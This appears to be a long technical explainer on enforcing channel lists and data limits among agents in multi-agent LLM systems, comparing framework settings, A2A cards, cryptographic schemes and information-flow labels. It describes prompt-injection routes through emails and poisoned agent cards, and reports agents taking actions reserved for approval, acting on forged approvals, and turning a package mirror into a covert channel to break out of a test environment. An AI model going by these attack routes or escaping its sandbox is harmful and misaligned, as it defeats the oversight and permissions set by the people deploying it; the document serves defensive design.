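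Some frameworks let a developer write a limit either as a rule that the software enforces or as an instruction to the model. Google Cloud's *Handoff rules* can force a transfer between a parent and a child agent, or block one until a condition is met. Google Cloud notes that instructions can achieve something similar, but that this control is not deterministic. Because the model may not follow an instruction, only the rule is very useful for security.

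| Framework | Default | Are channels one-way? | Does a reply need its own permission? | What happens to a forbidden message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen and AG2 Classic group chat | Any agent may speak after any other | Yes | Yes | The model choosing the next speaker doesn't get that agent as an option |
| Agency Swarm | Only listed pairs may start an exchange | Yes | No | The sender cannot start the exchange |
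| Google ADK transfers | Agents may transfer to parent, children and siblings | Yes, but nobody can close parent to child | Yes, transfers back to the parent have their own switch | The agent is not a valid target for a transfer |
| OpenClaw | Every agent may message every other | No | No | The software denies the call |
| Claude Code subagents | The main conversation may start any type | Yes, for starting work | No | The request to start the subagent fails |
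| Claude Code agent teams | Off; once on, any teammate may message any other | No | No | No channel list exists to forbid it |

### The second list in AutoGen's syntax

AutoGen's setting looks most like a channel list, and AG2's *Customized GroupChat flows* documents it in full. The code is no longer new. Microsoft's *AutoGen* page directs new users to a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, and AG2 keeps its own version in maintenance mode under the name AG2 Classic. With the six agents already defined, the second list looks like this:

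```python
second_list = {
    planner: [reader, records, writer, payments],
    reader: [writer],
    records: [planner],
    writer: [mailer],
}

team_chat = GroupChat(
    agents=[planner, reader, records, writer, mailer, payments],
    messages=[],
    max_round=20,
    allowed_or_disallowed_speaker_transitions=second_list,
    speaker_transitions_type="allowed",
)
```

The first block is a dictionary. The name before each colon is an agent that has just spoken, and the names in brackets are the agents that may speak next. Planner's line holds four of the seven channels, and the lines for Reader, Records and Writer hold one each. Mailer and Payments have no line because neither may hand the turn to anyone.

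The second block creates the chat. `agents` lists the members, `messages=[]` starts the conversation empty, and `max_round=20` caps it at twenty rounds. The next line attaches the dictionary. If the developer leaves that line out, all 30 transitions are allowed.

Changing `"allowed"` to `"disallowed"` in the last line would not stop the program from running, but the same dictionary would then forbid the seven intended transitions and permit the other 23, including Reader to Payments.

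### Order of work and security limits

The dictionary controls who speaks next in a group chat, but not who reads each message. Each message goes to a chat manager, which passes it to every member. Payments therefore receives Reader's report of the email, although no entry connects them. Reader also receives everything Records returns about a customer, whereas a separate channel would have given it only what Planner chose to pass on.

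Within a single chat, the turn order still gives Payments some protection. Payments acts only on its turn, and once Reader has spoken, only Writer and then Mailer can follow before the chat ends. AG2 clears the manager's history after a chat by default, but if a developer keeps it for the next chat, Payments may take its turn with an outsider's text already in its prompt.

The turn order also stops Planner from arranging both a refund and a reply in one chat, even though the second list lets it message both agents. This is because nobody may speak after Payments. The natural fix is to let Payments hand the turn back to Planner. Doing the same for Mailer, so that the team can go on to the next email, allows the sequence Reader→Writer→Mailer→Planner→Payments. A developer could easily make that change to fix a stalled workflow without noticing that it removes the protection for refunds.

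A list that fixes the order of work is meant to sequence tasks among cooperating agents, whereas a security limit has to hold even when an agent isn't cooperating. The difference is clear in a second method from AG2's documentation, in which a developer writes a function that picks the next speaker. In the worked example, the function picks the agent that runs code whenever the engineer's message contains a block of Python, so an attacker who can influence that message can route the conversation to the code-running agent. When none of its rules applies, the function picks a speaker at random. This keeps the conversation moving, but a security check should refuse instead.

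Many frameworks offer mainly the first kind of list. Li and colleagues describe LangGraph, another widely used framework, as supporting directed and conditional workflows, and CrewAI as providing sequential and hierarchical processes. Such a workflow can also act as a security limit if each agent receives only what the previous step hands it and has no other way to send anything. ADK comes close to this when a developer wraps one agent as a tool for another. The wrapped agent receives only structured input from its parent, which stays in control, though the wrapped agent's answer still goes back to the parent.

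A workflow diagram doesn't show whether these conditions hold, but a developer can find out by having Reader try to send a test phrase to Payments and then searching Payments' prompt for it. In the AutoGen chat above, the phrase would appear in that prompt.

### What an A2A agent card publishes

The settings described so far apply to agents inside one framework. Agents built by different companies need a common way to find and call each other, which the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) provides. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. By August 2026, more than 150 organizations supported it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project.

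An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed location on its web domain. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference describes a trimmed card that lists the agent's name, description, version and skills, and the interfaces through which others can call it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the full card can also state how a caller must authenticate, list optional features such as streaming, and carry a signature.

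In the customer-service team, Payments' card might list a skill called "issue refund", an address for requests and a requirement that callers present a token. Other agents can use the card to find out how to reach Payments, but it doesn't establish that only Planner should. If the company issues valid tokens to all six agents, the four besides Planner and Payments can call Payments too.

Attackers can also exploit the card. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that work goes to the attacker. Or the attacker can hide instructions in the card's description or example prompts. These enter the calling agent's prompt before the agents exchange any messages, so a channel list that covers only messages would miss the second attack.

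Version 1.0 of the protocol specifies exactly how to sign a card and check the signature. Even when the signature is valid, the deployer still has to decide whether to give the key's owner any work. Ghumare lists other things that A2A leaves open:

- It has no standard registry of agents, so a large organization must build or buy its own.
- A skill consists of a name, tags and examples with no formal meaning. Matching a task to an agent is therefore up to a language model or the deployer's own routing table.
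- The field that separates one customer's work from another's is a piece of text with no defined format.

Deployers can limit who sees an agent's card. The A2A Project suggests requiring authentication to read it, or having a registry show different cards to different callers. This makes the agent harder to find, but another agent that already has its address can still try to contact it.

The actual channel list therefore belongs with the recipient. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* advises configuring each agent to accept A2A connections only from coordinators whose cards match the expected identity and trust level. It also recommends a policy at each agent's address that names the callers allowed to invoke it. The second list would become six lists of callers, one for each recipient. Writer would accept Reader and Planner. Reader, Records and Payments would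 accept only Planner, Planner would accept only Records, and Mailer would accept only Writer.

Those lists have the same problem with replies as Agency Swarm's pairs. An A2A caller gets the result of the task it requested, so the entry that lets Planner call Reader also lets the email's text reach Planner.

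## What makes a channel list binding?

A channel list restricts an agent only if something outside that agent's control enforces it. The customer-service company could enforce the second list in the agents' prompts, in the program that runs the team, in a separate message broker or gateway, in the network, or through cryptographic tokens that agents must present. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but the stronger ones have different gaps and work best together.

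How well each one holds depends on what the attacker controls. A hostile email may steer Reader's model, which lets the attacker do whatever Reader's tools allow. An attacker who can run code on Reader's machine can also steal its keys and open network connections directly. If Reader has a tool for running code, steering the model may be enough to do both.

### An instruction in the prompt

The easiest method is to tell Reader in its prompt that it may send messages only to Writer, but an attacker who steers Reader can get it to ignore that instruction.

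Models also break such rules when nobody is trying to make them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) offered several models a mix of permitted and forbidden tools in 200 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool 11.5% of the time, even with a prompt that listed the permitted tools and ruled out all others. The range across models was 4 to 37%, according to *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026). The test was a little artificial because the models had to pick a tool every time, and it didn't cover messages between agents. But agents usually send messages through a tool, so a rule about recipients will probably fail in much the same way.

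Restrictions stated in words also become less effective as agents hand work on. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter and wait for approval before faxing it, even though it had access to the fax tool. Nobody attacked the agents. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks, but teams arranged as supervisor trees did so in 11.7%. The rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three, though the deeper trees also had more agents and more handoffs. Peer networks stayed at 0.7% but finished fewer tasks.

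Xu and colleagues compared two remedies. Checking every pending action against the user's original request reduced violations in all six model setups and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a formal policy down the chain of agents blocked so much legitimate work that completion fell by up to 36.3 points. These results suggest keeping one authoritative channel list and checking each message against it at delivery, instead of relying on Planner to pass the rules along.

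### A check in the program that runs the team

The orchestration program is the ordinary code that starts the agents, builds their prompts and delivers their messages. It can check each sender and recipient against the list before delivery, and instructions in an email cannot make it skip the check. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* represents a message as a triple of sender, recipient and text, and a tool call as a triple of agent, tool and arguments, so one policy checker could handle both.

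Such a program can also check where a request came from before it reached the last sender. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which tracks how events depend on one another, including across agents, and supports policies based on those dependencies through any number of steps. With a system like this, the company could forbid any refund whose request traces back to an outside email, however many agents handled it. That would protect Payments even under the first list, where Reader can write to Planner. It would also block honest customers' refund requests, so the company would need an exception, such as one for refunds an employee has approved.

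An attacker who only steers Reader's model can use Reader's permitted channels, but no others. But if Reader can run code in the orchestration program's process, the attacker may be able to change the list in memory or skip the check by calling Payments directly.

### A broker or gateway

A message broker moves the check into a separate program, preferably on a separate machine. Agents send every message to the broker, which identifies the sender from the credential on its connection, looks up the sender and recipient in the list, and either delivers the message or refuses it. An attacker running code on Reader's machine can no longer edit the list, but can still send Writer any message under Reader's name or attack the broker.

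*Prompts Don't Protect* tested this approach for tools. A proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw its options, and the rate of forbidden choices fell to zero for every model. This result follows from the design, since a model could not choose a tool it was not offered. The test did not include attempts to bypass the proxy. The equivalent for messages would be to offer Reader only Writer as a recipient. The broker should still check each delivery, because an attacker who can run code can request a recipient that Reader's tool never offered.

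AWS describes an agent gateway that checks each caller's identity token and trust level. AWS also recommends a second policy check in front of the tools. If Records reached the refund tool, that check could still refuse the call because it came from Records.

A broker can enforce the channel list only if the agents have no other way to reach one another. If Payments accepts connections from any machine in the company, an attacker on Reader's machine can bypass the broker.

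### Network rules

Network rules can close these bypasses. AWS advises dividing agents into public, internal and privileged trust zones, putting each zone in its own network segment, and opening only the necessary paths between them. A blocked connection never reaches the recipient's software, whatever code the attacker runs on Reader's machine.

Zones are much coarser than a channel list, though. Suppose the company puts Reader in the public zone, Payments in the privileged zone and the other four agents in the internal zone. The second list includes Planner→Reader, Reader→Writer and Planner→Payments, so the network has to allow traffic from internal to public, public to internal, and internal to privileged. If its rules name only zones, they permit 24 of the 30 possible channels instead of the list's seven. Reader cannot connect to Payments directly, but it can write to Planner again, and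 Planner can write to Payments.

The company could instead write a rule for each pair of network addresses. But two agents on one machine may share an address, and replies come back over the same connection.

AWS also warns that network segmentation alone doesn't verify the caller's identity. It lists relying only on network boundaries as a common mistake, because any agent that reaches another's address can then give it instructions. If an attacker on Records' machine can connect to Payments, the network rules don't stop the attacker from sending a request that claims to come from Planner. AWS therefore pairs segmentation with identity checks in the receiving software.

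Services that the network permits can fail too. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were in a test environment without direct internet access. According to *Subjects, Not Authors*, they turned a permitted package mirror (a local copy of software packages) into a channel for communicating with one another. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems by exploiting unknown flaws in the mirror and in those systems.

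### SAGA: permission as a key

With cryptographic tokens, the recipient refuses any request that doesn't carry proof of permission, whatever route the request took. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) builds such a system for agents that run on personal devices and belong to different people, such as two calendar agents arranging a meeting.

A central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and agents. Each user opens an account, and an outside identity service confirms that the user is human, which prevents agents from registering other agents. The user then registers each agent under a name such as alice@company.com:calendar_agent, along with its device and network address. The agent also gets long-term keys and a batch of one-time keys. It keeps the secret half of each key, and the public half goes to the Provider. The user signs the agent's details, and the Provider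 checks them and adds its own signature.

The owner of each agent also writes a contact policy. Each rule in it gives a pattern for callers' names and the number of one-time keys that a matching caller may receive. The paper's sample policy has four rules, in which an asterisk matches anything:

| Callers | One-time keys |
|---|---|
| alice@company.com:calendar_agent | 15 |
| *@company.com:calendar_agent | 10 |
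| *@company.com:* | 25 |
| bob@mail.com:* | 100 |

Alice's calendar agent matches the first three rules. The Provider applies only the most specific one, so the agent gets 15 keys. A colleague's calendar agent gets 10, and Alice's email agent gets 25. An agent belonging to carol@mail.com matches no rule, so the Provider refuses it. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

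The owner can block one agent by giving it a specific rule with a budget of −1, which overrides any broader rule that would admit it. Sometimes, though, neither of two matching rules is more specific. If the first rule instead covered all of Alice's agents, for example, her calendar agent would match both that rule and the one for the company's calendar agents. Owners are better off avoiding such overlaps.

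Alice's calendar agent then makes contact as follows:

1. It asks the Provider for access to the recipient. The Provider finds the matching rule, checks that some of the 15 keys remain, deducts one, and returns the recipient's address with the public half of a one-time key.
2. Alice's agent checks the signatures, opens an encrypted connection to the recipient and presents the one-time key. The recipient checks the Provider's signature on the details of Alice's agent.
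3. The two agents work out a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange.
4. The recipient creates an access token, encrypts it with a key derived from that secret, and sends it. The token contains the time of issue, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the public key of Alice's agent.
5. Alice's agent attaches the token to every request. The recipient checks that it issued the token to this agent, that the token hasn't expired and that some of its requests remain. Once the token runs out, Alice's agent has to return to the Provider for another key.

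A Diffie-Hellman exchange lets two parties compute the same secret without sending it. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. The recipient's one-time secret is 3, so it publishes the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. Alice's agent has the long-term secret 7 and publishes the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17. The recipient raises 17 to the power 3, Alice's agent raises 10 to the power 7, and both get a remainder of 14. The results match because each is the remainder of 5 raised to the power 3 × 7. An eavesdropper sees only 10 and 17, and with numbers of realistic size cannot feasibly work out the secrets from them. SAGA uses a version of this calculation based on elliptic curves.

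The token names the public key of Alice's agent, so another agent that steals the token cannot use it without also stealing her agent's keys. The key budget and the request limit together cap total use. If each token allows ten requests, 15 keys allow 150, after which the recipient's owner must grant more.

### What SAGA stops, costs and trusts

Syros and colleagues tried eight attacks on the system. Seven failed, including attempts to connect without a certificate, reuse an expired token, use another agent's token, and contact an agent whose policy didn't allow it. In the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid token connected normally, and only the token's expiry and request limit restrained it.

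An attacker who takes over a legitimate agent is in the same position. The attacker can use any tokens the agent already holds and get new ones, one key at a time, for every recipient that admits the agent. Copying the agent or sharing its keys gives the copies the same permissions and no more. In the customer-service team, this limits how many requests a hijacked Planner can send to Payments, but a single request is enough for a $900 refund.

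The protection costs little time. With the two agents in Europe and Asia and the Provider in the western United States, SAGA added 0.165 seconds per task. That was about 0.3% of the time needed to schedule a meeting, 0.6% for a joint expense report and 0.05% for a blog post. The cryptography took about 7 milliseconds, and most of the rest was the trip to the Provider. For m requests and a limit of Q requests per token, the overhead is

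(round-trip time + cryptography time) × ⌈m/Q⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A hundred requests need ten trips if Q is 10 and a hundred trips if Q is 1. A low limit gives a hijacked agent less room, but costs more time.

The agents completed all three tasks, which shows that the cryptography doesn't interfere with their work. But the two agents in each task had permission to talk, so the result doesn't show how much work a team loses when a policy blocks a channel.

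SAGA depends heavily on the Provider. Syros and colleagues assume that it follows the protocol and that nobody tampers with its records, though it may try to learn who contacts whom. Agents message each other directly, so an honest Provider never handles the contents. But recipients rely on it to apply their contact policies, and a dishonest Provider could give keys to agents that the recipient's owner never admitted. In the prototype, the Provider also issued the certificates that vouch for users, which concentrates trust further.

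In slides for a security conference, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) also addressed the risk that the Provider might fail. They run 2f + 1 copies of it to tolerate f failures, so five copies can survive the loss of two. With the register split into seven parts, they measured capacity for about 270 million agents. The copies protect against crashes, but not against a dishonest operator. They also used automated protocol checkers to prove that SAGA authenticates the agents and keeps their messages secret.

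### What MAGIQ changes

SAGA's contact policies cover only incoming contact. Alice can decide who may contact her agent, but she cannot stop it from contacting a stranger's agent whose policy allows it. This is a serious omission for anyone worried about leaks. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a system with rules for sending as well as receiving. The Provider allows contact only if both agents' owners permit it. In the customer-service team, Reader's sending rules would name only Writer. If someone later added Reader to Planner's receiving rules by mistake, Reader still could not contact Planner.

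MAGIQ also sets budgets for the number of sessions, the messages within each session and the time an agent may stay active. When two honest agents have different message or time limits, the lower one applies. If Planner may send 20 messages in a session but Payments accepts only five, Planner can send five. A coordinator can also have a total budget for all the agents it contacts on one task. These budgets help limit flooding, which a plain channel list handles only partly.

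A hash chain enforces the message budget. A hash function is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. For a budget of five, the sender starts with a secret value s₀ and applies the function five times to get s₅, which the sender's owner signs. The sender reveals s₄ with the first message, and the recipient confirms that hashing s₄ gives s₅. Each later message reveals the preceding value in the chain, starting with s₃. After revealing s₀, the sender has no values left, and the recipient refuses further messages. The time budget is weaker because it relies on an honest agent to track the time.

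MAGIQ's other change concerns quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful one could recover the secrets in a Diffie-Hellman exchange from the public values. A draft from the US standards agency NIST would deprecate such methods from 2030 and disallow them after 2035. MAGIQ uses signatures based on hash functions and encrypted connections designed to resist quantum attacks. Avizheh and colleagues compared its costs with SAGA's:

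| | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Time added to a two-agent task | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |
| Data exchanged to set up a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
| Data exchanged per request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |
| User's computing time to register an agent | 0.015 s | 36 s |

The 36 seconds are needed only once, and few teams would notice the extra time per task. The 42-fold increase in setup data may matter more for agents that open many short sessions.

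MAGIQ still relies on the Provider to follow the protocol. Avizheh and colleagues prove MAGIQ secure against attackers who corrupt agents before the protocol begins, but the proof doesn't cover agents taken over in the middle of a session, which a hostile email can do.

### What a valid identity leaves open

These methods can at best establish which agent sent a message and whether it had permission. Like the signature check in the refund attack, they don't reveal whether an attacker has manipulated that agent or whether the message is true. The SAGA slides list defending against prompt injection as a non-goal.

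Proof of identity can make a false message more persuasive. In their October 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues tested how models react to claims of approval that the models cannot check. When false claims came with authenticated, delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. Both models also acted on true claims more often, by about the same amount, so they trusted the claims more without getting better at telling true from false.

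That test combined identity with authority. When the researchers presented a verified identity alone, Claude acted on none of the false claims and Llama acted on 98.3%, the same rates as with unsigned claims. Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to zero. A designer therefore can't predict how a model will respond to a signature.

A gate on the action itself does not rely on the model's response. The gate that Zhu and colleagues built counts signers and checks that the signatures apply to this exact claim and action, and that the approval is still current. When the approval was invalid, Nemotron and Llama requested the protected action in more than half of cases, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude in none. The gate refused 257 requests in all. After each refusal, the researchers showed the model the true state of affairs, and it chose a safe alternative every time.

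The gate is only as reliable as its signers. In a separate test with Llama, false claims led to the protected action only when the attacker controlled enough signers, and then they always did. Only Llama qualified for that test, and all the tasks were synthetic, so the exact percentages matter less than the mechanism. The company could require two signatures on each refund, one from its order system and one from an employee, but if Planner held both signing keys, an attacker would only need to take over Planner.

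In the same study, when an identical final message arrived by different routes, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect on the models' choices. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, ten of 27 comparisons showed one, though no effect recurred in three models. A route seems to matter mainly because agents along it can alter the message. A token from the last sender does not show what earlier agents changed.

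### Why the topology need not be secret

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design holds that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard and replace, and not on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Relying on hiding the existence of Payments to protect it would go against this principle. SAGA fits the principle because a stranger who had read an agent's entire contact policy would still not get a key.

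Topologies are also hard to hide. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that reconstruct a team's channels from the messages its agents exchange. The best attack scored over 0.87 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed channels and false guesses. The attacker must first obtain the messages, perhaps by tricking an agent into revealing them.

Cheung and colleagues' defence, Illusion, adds fake channels that carry fake messages. It lowered the best attack's score to 0.62, so the attacker still learned a good deal. It also conflicts with least privilege, because a fake channel puts real text into the recipient's prompt, and an attacker who controls the sender may be able to use the channel. They choose fake channels that barely affect the team's normal output, but this doesn't show that the channels are safe when the sender is hostile.

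A company should choose its channels on the assumption that attackers have a copy of its channel list. Many attacks don't need the list. In the ServiceNow case, the Orchestrator found the more powerful agent for the attacker. The company still has no reason to publish the list, which may be commercially valuable and could help an attacker identify the central agents.

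## What may pass through a permitted channel, and does that protect private data?

The second list lets Planner write to Writer, and Planner has whatever customer data Records has sent it. Writer needs only the order's status and a delivery date to reply about a late parcel. But Planner can also send it the customer's phone number, old complaints and a note about a disputed payment, because the list controls which agents may write to which but doesn't limit what they send.

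Even without an attacker, an agent that is authorized to open a private record may send another agent more of it than that agent's task requires. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, argue that access controls miss this problem.

### How often do agents tell the wrong colleague?

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram measured how often this happens. They used 485 scenarios of corporate, financial, healthcare and legal work from AgentLeak, a public benchmark. Each scenario has a protected fact, such as an account number or a diagnosis, and a policy on who may have it. They ran each scenario in six team layouts, starting with the original pair of agents. The larger layouts added agents with no right to the protected fact, so the fact leaked whenever it reached one of them.

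The researchers monitored seven places where a fact can leave an agent: the final answer, messages to other agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs, and files the team produces. Their detector looked for exact copies and for recognizable formats such as card numbers. A language model then judged whether the remaining text revealed the fact in other words. On 299 borderline cases that people had labelled, it caught 30 of 32 leaks and raised three false alarms.

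These are the results with no attacker, using the model Qwen3-32B and the LangGraph framework:

| Layout | Agents | Two-way links | Scenarios in which the fact reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Star | 7 | 6 | 35.3% |
| Mesh | 4 | 6 | 45.6% |
| Mesh | 7 | 21 | 44.1% |
| Mesh | 10 | 45 | 44.7% |
| Tree | 7 | 6 | 49.9% |

The pair necessarily scores 0% because it has no added agents. Among the other layouts, the number of links doesn't predict leakage. The seven-agent star and tree each have six links, but the tree leaked in many more scenarios. The tree also leaked more than the seven-agent mesh, which has 21 links. Growing the mesh from four agents to ten increased the number of links more than sevenfold but barely changed the leakage rate.

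The layout mainly changed who received the fact. In all six layouts, including the pair, between 60.6% and 62.8% of scenarios had an unauthorized disclosure in at least one of the seven places. Attackers also made little difference, raising the tree's rate to 52.2% at most.

About 60% of first disclosures in messages, answers, logs and files came between the first and third turns. When an agent asked another to confirm a particular value, the protected fact leaked 25.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for any other kind of turn. A company whose prompts tell agents to double-check customer details with one another might want to remove that instruction.

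### The same layout in other software

The tree did worst in LangGraph but not in AutoGen, where Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the test. In AutoGen, the tree's rate was 24.7%, and the meshes had the highest rates, at up to 37.5%.

To find out why, the researchers sorted the tree runs by distance. In AutoGen, the fact reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs where at least one added agent was one step from the agent that first held the fact, but in only 2.8% of runs where all were at least two steps away. In LangGraph the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%, so distance gave no protection. AutoGen's agents have to repeat a fact from one message to the next and often drop it, whereas LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. The researchers think this explains the gap, but they haven't ruled out other differences, such as scheduling.

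The choice of model affected leakage even more. Across the larger layouts, GPT-5-mini leaked to added agents in 57 to 66% of scenarios and Gemini-3.7-Flash in 9 to 12%. Only Qwen's leak rate clearly peaked in the tree layout.

A separate test compared eight frameworks, each coordinating agents in its usual way, and counted unauthorized disclosures at all seven places. The disclosure rate was highest in AutoGen, at 43.4%, and lowest in Google's ADK, at 0.29%. LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI were between 21% and 26%. Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex and OpenAI's Agents SDK were below 0.7%.

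A leak rate may be low because agents got the secret wrong rather than because they protected it. When LlamaIndex's agents produced a value that the researchers could check, it was correct only 36% of the time. But the gap between the two groups of frameworks remained when the researchers counted only exact values. A company would learn more by planting fake customer details in its own system and searching for them afterwards than by studying its channel diagram.

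### When one agent is asking for the data

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Topology Matters* that trees and chains were among the safest layouts. In their test, MAMA, one agent receives a document containing invented personal data, and another, the attacker, asks for information as if the team's task required it. The agents then exchange messages for up to ten rounds. The table shows the share of personal details that the attacker recovered in teams of six.

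| Layout | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% |
| Star with the workers joined in a ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| Ring | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% |

GPT-4o leaked so little that its ranking is mostly noise. Llama leaked much less when the attacker was further from the data. When the data was at one end of the chain, an attacker next to it recovered 21.8% of the details. Each further step lowered that share, to 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and finally 1.3% at the far end.

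This ranking probably differs from the LangGraph one because the two tests define a leak differently. MAMA measures whether data reaches one particular agent, which may be several steps away. Ogundoyin and Ikram counted a leak when the fact reached any of the added agents, and a seven-agent team has five of them. MAMA's agents also receive only their neighbours' latest responses, so each agent on the route has to repeat the data, much as in AutoGen. It is therefore sensible to keep Records far from an agent that outsiders might control, but this won't stop Records from sending too much data to its nearest neighbour.

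In both studies, some kinds of data leaked far more often than others. In MAMA, dates and places leaked most, while card numbers and social security numbers almost never did. When Ogundoyin and Ikram ran Gemini in the tree, it forwarded structured identifiers such as phone and account numbers in at most 3.7% of cases, but internal notes in 36.4% and criminal history in 63.6%. Models seem more likely to pass on data that reads like useful background than data that looks like a secret.

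### Filtering by recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter, RECONS, that checks what agents send before it arrives. It works in three steps:

1. **Detect.** Pattern matching, a model that recognizes names and similar items, and a language-model judge look for protected facts.
2. **Decide.** The filter looks up whether this recipient may have this fact. If so, the fact passes unchanged.
3. **Transform.** Otherwise, the filter encrypts an account number into another of the same format, swaps a name for a consistent pseudonym, or rewrites the sentence. If none of these works, it deletes the fact.

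If Planner sends Writer a customer's name and account number, and Writer may see only the name, RECONS leaves the name and disguises the number.

On 405 scenarios reserved for testing, RECONS cut the share of unauthorized disclosures that got through from 96.7% to 29.25%. Blanket redaction, which deletes every protected fact it detects, cut it slightly further, to 28.3%, but kept only 20.5% of the authorized disclosures, compared with 94.1% for RECONS.

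That second comparison is weaker than it looks. It rests on 303 authorized disclosures from just ten scenarios. The paper also reports a score of 0% for using no filter, which is odd because such a system deletes nothing. And a simpler version of RECONS, which used one list of shareable fields for all recipients, kept all the authorized disclosures and let through 29.81% of the unauthorized ones. Most of the advantage over blanket redaction therefore seems to come from having a policy on what agents may share, rather than from checking who receives it. Checking the recipient would matter more in a team whose members are entitled to different information.

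Detection is the larger problem, since 95.5% of the remaining unauthorized disclosures were facts the filter failed to detect. Blanket redaction with the same detector would miss them too. More than half of the facts that are sensitive only because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, got through, compared with 17.6% of names and addresses. The filter is therefore weakest on the kind of information that models most readily pass on.

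The researchers also tried a stricter rule based on reach, which withheld a fact from an authorized agent if that agent could pass it to an unauthorized one. They left the rule out because it blocked 14 of 17 legitimate disclosures in a small test. Reach is useful for tracing attacks but too restrictive for deciding who may receive a fact, because almost every agent in a connected team can reach an unauthorized one.

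### Labels that travel with the data

RECONS has to recognize private data after an agent has put it into words. The alternative is to label data at its source and have the software track the label.

The idea comes from military computing. In 1973 David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula published a formal model of the US Defense Department's rules for classified information. Every document has a level, such as public, secret or top secret, and every user has a clearance. Users may not read documents above their clearance or write to documents below it. The second rule stops someone with secret clearance from copying a secret into a public file.

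Applying this rule strictly would prevent the customer-service team from sending personal replies. Customer records are confidential and email leaves the company, so no agent that had read a record could email the customer. Bell and LaPadula allowed exemptions for trusted subjects, but someone must first show that a subject is trustworthy, which is hard to do for a language model.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts labels to AI agents in a system called FIDES. Each piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. When the software combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only those allowed to read both pieces may read the result.

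Suppose Planner and Payments may read a customer's phone number, while Planner, Writer and Mailer may read the order's status. The permitted readers of a message based on both are

{Planner, Payments} ∩ {Planner, Writer, Mailer} = {Planner}.

Planner could not send that message to Writer, even though the channel list allows Planner to message Writer. FIDES can also block consequential actions, such as payments, when untrusted text may have influenced the request.

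The software can't determine which parts of a prompt shaped a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt. Once Planner has read one phone number, FIDES treats all of Planner's later messages as containing it.

FIDES keeps restricted data out of the prompt where possible. The agent sees a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool, and the software fills in the real value. If the agent needs information about the hidden text, a second model without tools reads the text and answers. A developer can limit that answer to yes or no.

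Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks for single agents. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. But FIDES completed fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, with 52.5% against 98.8% in banking and 59% against 75% in office work. Some of the banking tasks failed by design, because they told the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%, so it would probably lose fewer tasks with today's models.

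Labels also miss information that an agent reveals through its choices. If Planner contacts Payments only about customers who have disputed a charge, Payments can infer the dispute from the arrival of a message, whatever the message contains.

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software treats the output of any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the customer database, the software therefore treats its data as public, a mistake that fail-safe defaults are meant to prevent. Microsoft has asked users whether it should make the default stricter.

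### Sending only what the task needs

A label can establish that Writer may read a customer's record, but not how much of it Writer needs. The *MNC* (minimum-necessary communication) system attaches a contract to each disclosure. The contract specifies the purpose, the recipient, the permitted fields, when it expires, where the data may go next, and whether an agent may store the data in memory.

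Xu and colleagues give the example of an agent that knows when a user is unavailable, and why. Another agent, the coordinator, needs only one workable time to arrange a meeting. Deleting words such as "medical" from the user's calendar may not hide the reason, because the pattern of absences can reveal it. The contract therefore lets the coordinator receive a single time slot and use it for one turn, but forbids forwarding or storing it.

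The application's developer supplies several possible messages, from a full explanation to the bare time slot. MNC discards any that break the contract or contain too little for the recipient to do its job, then sends the remaining message with the lowest estimated risk. It checks the contract again whenever an agent tries to forward, log, store or retrieve the message. A message based on an earlier one can tighten the earlier message's limits but not loosen them.

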